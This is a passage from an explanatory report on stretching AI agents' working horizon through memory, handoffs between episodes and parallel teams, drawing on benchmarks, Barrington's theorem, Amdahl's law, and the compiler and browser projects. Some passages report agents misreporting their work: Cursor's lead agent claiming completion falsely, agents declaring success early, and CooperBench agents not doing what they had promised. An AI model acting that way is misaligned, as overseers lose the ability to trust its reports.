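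Loading the full record would avoid this, but models often fail to use information in their context window. Chen and Paracha tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on requests where the user had stated a preference earlier in the conversation. The model followed the preference 3.3% of the time with the whole conversation in its context window, and 60.5% of the time with their memory system, Leto, which gives the model a short profile of the user before every request. On LongMemEval, a test with histories of about 110,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), the model answered 51.6% of questions correctly from the full history and 73.2% from about 1,200 tokens that Leto had selected. On another test, with histories of about 28,000 tokens, the model did slightly better with the full history than with Leto. Selection therefore seems to help once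 the record is long, at least for a model this weak.

### Chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones

Two benchmarks test memory on connected work rather than on questions about a past conversation. *MemoryArena* contains chains of tasks in shopping, travel planning, web search, mathematics and physics, where each step depends on earlier ones. A shopping chain has six purchases. *StuLife* simulates a student's semester as 1,284 tasks in order, so the agent might attend a lecture and need its content in an exam hundreds of tasks later. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 207 graded tasks that need information from more than 50 tasks earlier.

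Chen and Paracha ran *MemoryArena* with GPT-5 mini, and Li and colleagues ran *StuLife* with GPT-5.4 nano, both small OpenAI models. The rates are comparable only within a column. A dash means the researchers didn't report that combination.

| What the agent could draw on | *MemoryArena* success rate | *StuLife* pass rate, distant recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 10.6% | 24.8% |
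| Whatever each instance copied out for the next | – | 32.0% |
| The full record, in the context window | 14.8% | – |
| Passages found by similarity search | 16.2% | – |
| Letta, a memory system with its own store and search | 18.0% | 61.8% |
| Leto | 18.3% | – |
| The full record, as data the agent can search with code | – | 69.9% |

Leto's 18.33%, often the headline result, is an average over the five kinds of chain, and for web search it counts only whether the agent got the final question right. In shopping, Leto scored about 53% for progress within a chain but completed no chains. Its lead over Letta, a third of a percentage point, is too small to mean much. Two other memory systems did worse than no memory.

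Memory helped more as chains got longer. In shopping, Leto's advantage over no memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. In search, it grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. Still, more than four in five chains failed under the best system, so good memory didn't make this model reliable over even six dependent steps.

In *StuLife*, Li and colleagues used a scaffold called JAZ. When an instance has nearly filled its context window, it writes a summary and a list of next steps, then starts a successor. It also passes on the complete record of what has happened, as data that the successor can search by writing code. The successor doesn't have to read the record unless it needs something from it.

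One exam question, which depended on a lecture the agent had attended 497 tasks earlier, shows why this worked. In one run, the agent reached the question after 69 handoffs. The instance working at that point searched the record for the names in the question, found the lectures in one turn and answered correctly in the next. In a comparison run, instances could start successors but had to copy their instructions by hand each time. After dozens of handoffs, the copies no longer included the warning that the exam tested the lectures or the method for keeping a record. The last instance answered from general knowledge and got the question wrong. Letta kept the record but searched it by similarity, and it returned lectures on different protocols with similar names.

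If each instance has a 99% chance of copying an instruction correctly, the instruction has only about a 50% chance of surviving 69 handoffs. It doesn't degrade if every instance reads the same unedited file. In a chain of several hundred episodes, instances should therefore copy as little as possible and point to the originals wherever they can.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the notes from that of the rest of the scaffold. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its test environments clear a model's context window whenever it is nearly full. Before each clearing, the model writes a file of limited length, and afterwards it receives only the file's location. At the first clearing, the researchers continued the same episode in three ways: with its own notes, with notes from a different episode and with no notes. Episodes did best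 with their own notes and worst with none. Notes from a different episode helped a little, which suggests that some of what notes carry is general advice about the kind of work, not facts about the project.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to keep better notes, which raised its average success rate over five kinds of task from 45.3% to 64.6%. When they left the model's own notes out of the training signal, most of the gain disappeared. The gain was 16 to 17 points smaller when the model used compaction or special memory tools instead of ordinary files. The researchers attribute this to the model's familiarity with file commands from its original training, so it doesn't necessarily show that files preserve more. They trained only small models, but the result implies that developers can train models to take better notes, and that today's handoffs are probably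 worse than they need to be.

### How little could a handoff carry?

The experiments measure what current agents lose, but theoretical computer science shows that a chain has to pass on surprisingly little in principle. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that a chain can compute anything a circuit of logarithmic depth can, even if each member passes on only one of five symbols.

A circuit is a network of gates that combine bits using AND, OR and NOT. Its depth is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. Logarithmic depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of input bits. Circuits of this kind can add and multiply numbers and tell whether most of a list of votes are "yes".

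In Barrington's chain, each member reads one bit of the input and receives one of five symbols from its predecessor. It has two rules for rearranging the symbols, one for when the bit is 0 and one for when it is 1. It applies the rule that matches its bit and passes on the resulting symbol, which carries about 2.3 bits of information. The last symbol gives the answer.

Barrington's chain can find out whether most of 1,000 ballots say "yes" without passing along a running total, which would take about 10 bits. It rereads the ballots many times in a fixed order. To compute "A and B", the chain runs the steps for A, then the steps for B, then the steps for A in reverse and the steps for B in reverse. If either A or B is false, its steps do nothing, the other's steps cancel out, and the symbol ends up where it started. If both are true, the steps don't cancel, because the order of the rearrangements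 matters, and the symbol ends up somewhere else. Each layer of the circuit makes the chain up to four times longer, so a circuit of depth *d* needs at most 4^*d* members, or about a million at depth 10.

A longer chain can therefore make up for a very small handoff, but someone has to design the chain. Before the first member starts, the designer has decided which bit each member will read and which two rules it will follow. The members don't need to understand the problem, because all of that understanding went into the design. MAKER's million-move run depended on its researchers in the same way. The theorem also assumes that no member makes a mistake. Because the rules only rearrange symbols, two different symbols can never become the same one later, so a single wrong symbol makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake undoes it.

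Shared files make a chain of episodes more powerful still. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed number of internal states no matter how long it runs, and it keeps everything else on a tape it can read and rewrite. A series of short episodes with a small handoff and a large store of files is similar. The theory of computation allows such a series to do arbitrarily long work if it has the right program.

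A six-month project rarely starts with the right plan, because what to do in the fourth month depends on what happened in the third. Its notes have to contain enough for a later instance to revise the plan as well as follow it, including why earlier instances made their choices and which attempts failed. Summaries tend to drop these details.

### Experience that nobody wrote down

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can ever carry enough. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that people are useful mainly because they get better with practice. They build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements, whereas a model starts every session at the same level. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong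 for the next student to read. Patel thinks no notes, however detailed, would produce a student who can play. He has also seen a coding agent undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction, because the summary left out why the optimisation had been made.

People, at least, work much faster on a project they know well, as the gap between contractors and maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison shows. A chain of agents that stays at the level of a newcomer for six months might be similarly slow on every piece of work. Better checks wouldn't fix this, because they catch faults but don't speed up the work.

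Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that AIs are far better than people at picking up where someone left off from written material. One reason is speed, since a model with a context window of a million tokens can take in roughly 750,000 words in minutes, which would take a person about 50 hours. The saxophone comparison also fits people better than models. A student's progress is in their lips, fingers and ear, which reading doesn't train. A model's weights normally don't change while it works, so whatever it has learned since the start of an episode is in the text in its context window. Patel notes that a model helping him write an essay improves as he corrects it, but loses the improvement by the next session. If a scaffold saved the whole session and loaded it again, the improvement should come back, whereas a human colleague couldn't recover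 a lost skill by rereading their notes.

Models are therefore limited more by the amount of experience than by an inability to write it down. One session fits in a context window, but the full record of a six-month project doesn't, so someone has to choose what to leave out. Patel's objection remains strong wherever that choice is hard to make in advance. The test in which GPT-4o mini ignored preferences in its context also shows that a model can read something without learning from it, although newer models may do better.

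Between episodes, some systems now try to choose what to carry forward. Leto rereads its stored conversations when no one is using it and rewrites its profile of the user and its account of the task. Anthropic describes a process called "dreaming", in which Claude organises its memory and corrects mistakes in it. Both are attempts to turn a long record into something closer to experience, but neither company's description makes clear how much of an expert's skill is kept.

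Li and colleagues tested learning during use more directly, on 417 tasks in *AppWorld*, a simulation of nine everyday phone and computer apps. One instance of GPT-5.4 assigned the tasks in batches to workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. After each batch, it saw which tasks had failed, read their records and rewrote the workers' instructions and tools. The workers completed 74.2% of tasks, compared with 67.5% when nothing carried over between tasks, so the rewritten instructions and tools removed about a fifth of the failures. Part of that gain may come from what the stronger model already knew rather than what it learned during the tasks.

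These tasks also suited written lessons. They were short and similar to one another, and the supervising instance received full test results after each one. A lesson such as which command to use for a payment is easy to put into words. Patel's objection is most plausible for work that gives little feedback and teaches lessons that are hard to state, such as judging which research idea deserves another month. The *AppWorld* result provides little evidence about whether notes can carry lessons of that kind.

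## How much do many instances working at once add?

In the chains described so far, each episode starts after the previous one ends. A scaffold can also run many episodes at once, with each instance working on a different piece of the project. Developers have written very large programs this way, including a compiler and a web browser. More instances can shorten a project, but there is weaker evidence that they let agents finish projects that a single instance couldn't.

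### The ceiling on speed

Suppose instances could do 900 hours of the six-month, 1,000-hour project side by side, while the other 100 hours consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. One instance working at a person's speed would take 1,000 hours. Sixteen instances would finish the divisible part in about 56 hours but still need 100 for the remaining steps, so they would finish the project in about 156 hours, 6.4 times as fast as one instance.

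The general formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and was first applied to computers with several processors. If *p* is the share of the work that instances can do in parallel and *n* is the number of instances, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Share of work that is divisible | 4 instances | 16 instances | 100 instances | No limit on instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
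| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 50.3 | 100 |

Amdahl's law ignores the time that instances spend dividing up the work and combining the results, so real teams should fall short of it. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this by assigning sets of twenty small programming tasks in advance to teams of one to five agents. When 18 of the 20 tasks were independent, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, while the law would allow up to 3.6 for five agents. When 16 of the tasks depended on one another, teams used almost six times as much text as a single agent and finished only about 13% faster.

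Teams did worse when agents chose their own tasks. The median speed-up across all task sets fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work and started tasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage was that fast agents could pick up the work of slow ones instead of waiting for them.

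Extra copies also leave part of the horizon problem unsolved. The 100 serial hours in the example are 25 times the agent's four-hour horizon, so they still require a chain of short episodes with good notes and checks. Other instances can check or repeat each step, as in MAKER's voting, but they can't start a step until the previous one is finished.

Amdahl's law assumes a project of fixed size, while Gustafson's law covers extra workers doing more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies both laws to AI agents. In its model, agents do the routine parts of a job in parallel, while the novel parts wait for a person's judgment. A person with more agents can finish many more routine jobs, but a mostly novel job hardly speeds up. If agents could make those judgments themselves, the novel parts would go at machine speed, though some decisions might still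 have to wait for others.

### Speed and reach

Amdahl's law assumes that one worker could finish the whole project alone, given enough time, but it is unclear whether an agent with a short horizon could.

In principle, running instances in parallel only adds speed. One running copy could do the work of sixteen by loading each one's context in turn, doing a little of its work and saving the result, much as a computer with a single processor runs many programs. It would end with the same files but take up to sixteen times as long. If sixteen instances can finish a project in two weeks, one copy could finish it in about 32 weeks, unless the project has an earlier deadline.

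Parallel work usually involves dividing the labour, and that division may be what lets agents complete longer projects. Each instance starts with an empty context window and one small job, and instances can check one another's work. A chain of single episodes can have both advantages too, so a useful experiment would compare a team with one agent that gets the same amount of computing and, preferably, restarts regularly with a clean context. The two largest projects described below had no such comparison, so they show what teams can do but not how much working in parallel contributed.

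### Sixteen instances write a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and it produced 100,000 lines of code, or about $10 and 50 lines of finished program per session. Even if every instance ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

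Each session was an episode, because it started in a fresh container (an isolated working environment) with no memory of earlier ones. The scaffold ran every instance through the same loop:

1. The instance claims a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, for example one for the code that reads "if" statements. If two instances claim the same task, Git accepts only the first claim, and the second instance has to choose something else.
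2. It works on its own copy of the program, merges in the changes that other instances have made, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
3. The scaffold starts a new session in a fresh container.

No instance was in charge, and the instances could not message one another. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem. They kept progress files for their successors, and an instance stuck on a fault often kept a list of failed approaches.

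Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He found existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He considers a nearly perfect test essential, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. Because the agents have limited context, he made the tests print only a few lines and save the rest to a file. He also added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each instance got a different sample, so together they covered all the tests without any one instance spending hours on the full set.

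While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each instance could take a different failure. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single enormous test, so almost none of the work at that stage could be divided. All sixteen instances ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

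Carlini got the project moving again with a test that used GCC, an established C compiler. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the test could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC. This let instances look for different faults in different files. Another technique then found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

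The kernel hadn't changed, but a better test split one serial problem into many parallel ones. How much of a project can be divided therefore depends partly on how its makers can test it. The better test here, though, relied on a finished program that already did what the new one was supposed to do, and few projects have such a program.

Near the end, new features and repairs often broke existing functions, even after Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. He also couldn't fix several remaining problems. For example, Linux needs a piece of code to start on common PC processors, and the new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes when the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces also run less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini thinks the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. In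 the terms of the repair model, the agents may have been making errors almost as fast as they could fix them.

The model also mattered a great deal. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the series. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and the models before it could barely produce a working compiler.

### Hundreds of agents build a browser

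Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, tried an even larger project, writing a web browser from scratch. The engineer Wilson Lin describes a series of failed designs, and the one that eventually worked, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) and at more length in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026).

Lin first had a single agent write a plan, then repeatedly prompted it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its work, declared success too early and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then gave twenty agents equal status and a shared file for recording who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and the twenty together did only as much work as one to three agents would. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of two from twenty agents corresponds to a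 project in which only about 53% of the work can be done in parallel, so the lock had made roughly half of the work serial.

Carlini's instances also used locks, but each lock covered one task, so an instance that lost a claim could take another task. Cursor's agents all had to queue for the same file. Lin tried replacing the lock with a check that rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This was more robust, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes because nobody was responsible for the whole browser. They made little progress despite a lot of activity. Carlini's tests may have protected his project from this, because they kept showing the instances something that didn't work.

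The next design gave the agents different jobs. A planner set out the work, a lead agent assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and a plan made at the start couldn't adapt to what the workers found. Lin therefore merged the planner into the lead agent so it could plan continuously. This overloaded the lead agent, which now had to explore, plan, assign tasks, review code, merge results and decide when to finish. It began to stop at random, do the work itself and claim that the project was complete.

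In the final design, planning and coding are separate:

- A root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for. It studies the current state of the code and creates specific tasks, but writes no code.
- When part of the project is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own.
- Workers each take one task and work on their own copy of the code. They don't know about the rest of the system or communicate with other workers.
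- When a worker finishes, it writes a single handoff for the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what it did, along with any concerns, surprises and departures from the instructions.

Information moves up to the planners with the widest view, and no worker needs to keep track of hundreds of others. Lin also removed an agent that combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

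Over about a week, this system wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files, with hundreds of workers running at once. At its peak, it made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour, though many of these may have been repairs to earlier changes.

Lin let the agents commit code that contained errors. When he had required every commit to be perfect, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. After he relaxed the rule, he reports, the error rate stayed small and roughly constant, and a final cleaning pass could prepare a version for release. The repair model predicts a small, steady error rate when agents fix errors quickly enough, but Lin gives no measurements of the rate.

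Outside reactions were sceptical at first because the project's automated checks were failing and the published code lacked build instructions. Cursor added instructions within days, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, built and ran the browser. Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, though the tab name was garbled, Google's buttons had the wrong style, and a large plus sign appeared beside one of them. Willison found the result very impressive and had not expected a browser of this quality until 2029, but he did not expect projects like it to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

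Cursor also used long-running agents to convert part of its own product from Solid to React, two toolkits for building web interfaces. The job took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. This kind of work should suit agents because the old version shows what the new one has to do, and the product's existing checks can detect many mistakes. The result passed those checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

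### What people supplied

The sixteen instances and the browser's agents worked for days without instructions from a person, but people had made many of the decisions that kept the projects coherent, some only after earlier attempts had failed.

| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A compiler with no outside components, compatible with GCC and able to build Linux, plus some choices about its internal design | Written instructions, which Lin revised between runs, and published web standards |
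| Tests | Existing compiler test suites, build scripts for real programs and new tests for mistakes that Carlini noticed | Automated checks and enforced time limits |
| Scaffold | The loop, containers, task locks and short test reports | Planners and workers, after several failed designs |
| Corrections | Stricter checks when new features broke old ones, and the GCC test for the kernel | A new structure for the code, a list of forbidden libraries and tools to limit the use of memory |

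Lin's corrections concerned the kind of judgment that a time horizon measures poorly. The first simple version of the browser had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on his own specification. His instruction to implement web standards was so vague that agents spent their time on obscure features. Agents also didn't work out that the browser should be fast. The successful week came after people had written these lessons into the instructions.

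Both developers worked for companies that sell coding agents, and they were reporting successful projects. Neither reports giving one instance the same number of sessions in sequence. Controlled experiments fill part of that gap, though on much smaller projects.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions. Each team had roughly the same total number of rounds of work as a single agent. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, the agents discussed the task, reported to a lead agent, or did both.

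The table shows how the four kinds of team changed the single agent's average score, as a percentage of that score.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
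| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). They did better in finance because the work divides naturally. One agent looked into news and regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and a lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and ran out of rounds before it had covered much.

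In PlanCraft, the agent crafts an object from materials it holds. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Each move in a task like this changes the situation for the next, so the other agents' information quickly becomes outdated. They need messages to update it, and on a fixed budget those messages use up effort that a single agent would have spent on the problem.

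Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the overhead of coordination then outweighs the gains. Their statistical model, which uses measurements of the task, the model and the team, picked the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well they will do. Some tests were also small, with only 20 tasks per configuration in both software benchmarks.

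### When pieces overlap

Separate pieces of work on a large program often touch the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle this with 652 tasks, each asking for two new features in a real open-source program. The features are compatible, but in most tasks the obvious ways of writing them conflict. In one condition, a single agent wrote both features. In the other, two agents each wrote one in separate copies of the program, and could send messages but not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

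Across five models, pairs of agents completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents, although pairs had twice as many actions available. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 307 to 168. The researchers' estimates of the loss range from 30% to about 50%, depending on the measure. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent had its own feature to write, some decline was unavoidable because more features had to work. If failures were independent, this alone would lower success to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

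Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages to each other, which reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. In one failure, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use. In 50 failed runs that the researchers read closely, the most common cause was an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing, followed by an agent not doing what it had promised. Since the two agents worked in separate copies of the code, neither could check the other's claims.

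*CooperBench* merged the code only once, at the end, whereas Carlini's instances merged constantly and tested the result. But tests don't fully solve the problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave agents the correct tests. On cases it classes as contradictory, an agent that knew both requirements passed 98% of the time, compared with 38% for parallel agents that each knew only one. Performance recovered when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. For overlapping work, a chain can therefore do better than a team, but each agent has to wait for the one before it. The paper notes that this becomes impractical with hundreds of agents.

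### What one agent can do instead

More recent experiments used newer models and much larger tasks. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to build whole programs. In the *ProgramBench* benchmark, an agent gets a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and must write its own version. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. The researchers ran one setup with a single agent and another with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents.

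On 30 randomly chosen *ProgramBench* tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.2% of the tests alone and 77.4% with subagents. The team cost 3.2 times as much and took 40 minutes on average, compared with 39 for the single agent. On *NL2Repo*, a second benchmark that provides only a written description, subagents raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% and cut the time from 27 minutes to 19, at 3.8 times the cost. A main agent with typically seven to ten subagents was therefore 1.4 times as fast as a single agent on *NL2Repo* and no faster on *ProgramBench*. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same *ProgramBench* task differed by about seven points on average, which makes gains of one to three points hard to trust.

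Subagents helped more on the hard *ProgramBench* tasks, but less with each new model. They added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The older single agent stopped as soon as its own narrow tests passed. An added one-sentence instruction to try out every part of the original program first raised its score by 6.7 points at only 50% more cost. The newest model worked longer without being told to.

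Lyu and colleagues then ran three hard tasks for many hours and told agents to continue whenever they stopped. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, they either let it resume or started a chain of fresh sessions from the same code, clearing the context every three hours. The chain progressed faster than the resumed agent over the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one. A new team starting from the same code improved sooner than the chain but cost more. At equal spending, the team was about level with the chain when using GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5 points behind it when using GPT-6.1 Sol. In these tests, a series of single episodes gained about as much from a fresh start as a parallel team did, which fits the view that parallel work mainly adds speed.

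One exception was a task on delta, a tool that displays the differences between files. The GPT-5.6 Sol team stayed ahead of every single-agent run at equal cost. The team had divided its code into 22 files, while the single agent had put all 7,728 lines in one. Cleaner structure may be a benefit of dividing the work, but this was one task with one run per setup, and newer single agents also wrote more files without help.

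Teams also damaged their own programs more often. Of 30 long multi-agent runs, two ended with a program that couldn't be built, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. In one run, the main agent added a check to code that every input passed through, and the check rejected any piece of text followed by a line break. It then ran 27 tests, but all used one-line programs, so none exposed the fault. In another test, where agents were rebuilding the programming language Lua, the main agent gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed a connection between the core and the libraries that no agent had been asked to build. Only a planner that knows how the pieces fit together is likely to notice such a gap, because each worker can finish its own piece correctly without closing it.

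### Where extra instances help most

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 models on all 200 *ProgramBench* tasks, both as single agents and in teams. Each team's lead agent could use its helpers for only one stage of the work at a time: planning, writing code or checking it. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer. Teams in which the lead waited for its helpers took more than three times as long as a single agent.

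A lead agent that used helpers only for planning did as well as one that used them for everything, at half the cost. Agents working on *ProgramBench* get no explanation of how the original program behaves, so the planners could explore different parts of it at the same time before anyone wrote code. A strong lead with weaker, cheaper planners got almost half of the gain of an all-strong team for 14% of the extra cost, but with cheap code writers it did worse than a single strong agent.

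Adding planners kept improving the score, but extra writers and checkers stopped helping beyond about four. More writers produced more files for the lead to combine, and more checkers found little new. On a different benchmark that supplied an outline of the program, helpers were most useful for writing code. Extra instances therefore seem to help most at whichever stage limits the project's progress.

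Cursor's browser project used hundreds of workers, far more than four, but it also had many planners and a program with many separate parts. Lin measured how much code the system produced rather than how a smaller team would have scored on the same tests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Samway and colleagues' teams gained most on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard ones, which suggests that the scaffold's design strongly influences which projects benefit.

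A scaffold can have many instances each attempt the whole project and keep the best result, instead of dividing the work among them. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares the two approaches. With independent attempts, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised a team's score by about twice as much as it raised the best independent attempt's. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one large team or 100 separate agents.

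In the same experiments, teams of ten agents running a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, overtook single GPT-5.6 Sol agents at equal cost. The comparison is rough, because one model's cost was based on computer time and the other's on the amount of text, but it suggests that running more agents can sometimes substitute for a better model. Keeping the best attempt also requires a reliable way to score the attempts, because otherwise extra attempts only give someone more work to judge.

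## Which projects cannot be cut into short pieces?

Chains and teams of agents both depend on someone dividing the project into pieces. In 2023, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued that very long projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be divided into parts that don't need the full context of the project. He had proposed grading AI systems by time. A one-hour AGI (artificial general intelligence) would beat most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts had an hour for each task, and a one-year AGI would beat them when they had a year. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to be better than people at practically everything, even though some projects take people much longer than a year.

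A reader replied that in mathematics, finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part. The reader guessed that a system with the reasoning of an average undergraduate, running at enormous speed, could do what a mathematician does in a year but not what one does in fifty years.

The history of Fermat's last theorem supports the reply. In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Later mathematicians divided the problem in the obvious way, by proving it for one value of *n* or one group of values at a time, but there are infinitely many values. In 1986, Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of equations that had seemed unrelated. Andrew Wiles then spent about eight years proving enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem, including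 about a year repairing a gap in his first proof. In 1900, an endless supply of capable mathematicians, each working for a short time, would not have known which pieces to work on.

The finished proof does divide into parts that different people can study separately. Ngo's claim may therefore be true of a completed project but false of the same project at its start. An AI might still be able to find a good division, but finding one is a different skill from doing small pieces quickly, so a short task measures only the latter.

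Ngo's parts can also last up to a year, about 500 times as long as the four-hour agent's horizon. A reader of Redwood Research's blog made the much stronger guess that most tasks divide into eight-hour pieces. If so, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do well-specified projects of almost any length once another instance had divided them up. The reader set aside tasks that need a lot of computing, and wondered what a week-long problem that is hard to divide would look like. One candidate is METR's example of a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

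### Months of work from short runs

The best evidence for the reader's view is Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. He estimated that, as of March 2026, public models in a good scaffold had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that a program can check easily and cheaply and that don't require ideas nobody has published on the internet. He assumed that the AI's total budget was roughly what a person would cost.

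Greenblatt thinks that the horizon on these tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and that a factor of more than 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. He thinks the horizon is longer because the AI can write a set of tests, see what fails, fix it and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision usually does little damage because a later test exposes it. Several instances can write tests independently, so a mistake in one set need not ruin the project. This is an example of the repair model. Greenblatt thinks agents' horizons on such tasks have already begun to grow faster than exponentially.

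Greenblatt divides tasks into three groups by how hard they are to check. In the easiest group, the agent can easily check its own work as it goes. In the middle group, a developer can score the result for training or testing, but the agent can't easily check it during the task. In the hardest group, even the developer struggles to score the result. Greenblatt thinks the gap in performance between the easiest and middle groups is much larger than the gap between the middle and hardest ones. If he is right, a benchmark with reliable scoring doesn't show that agents could chain the same kind of work over months, because that depends on whether the agent has a way to check its work between episodes.

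The need for ideas is a separate obstacle to dividing a project into short pieces. Some software consists mostly of many small jobs, and an agent can make steady progress by doing them one after another. Greenblatt says programs in which many processes interact at once, and programs that rely heavily on clever algorithms, are much harder to build this way.

He tested these ideas with a scaffold he wrote, which mostly divides tasks among instances. The table shows his estimates of how much the agents achieved, measured in the time a person would need.

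| Kind of work | Progress | What held the agents back |
|---|---|---|
| Two software projects of roughly 3 to 30 person-years, easy to check | 3 to 12 months of useful work | Poor priorities, stopping too early and low code quality |
| Improving an AI system that people had already optimised, easy to check | A few days to just over a week | Finding ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each |
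| Fairly straightforward AI safety research | Pieces of a day to a few weeks | Poor judgment about what was good |

One of the software projects was close to beating, or had beaten, a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but probably worse than the best free program of its type. Neither project was finished in the ordinary sense, and the agents did between 1% and a third of the work each one required. The estimate of 3 to 12 months is therefore stronger evidence that short runs can add up to a lot of useful labour than that they can finish a project of several years.

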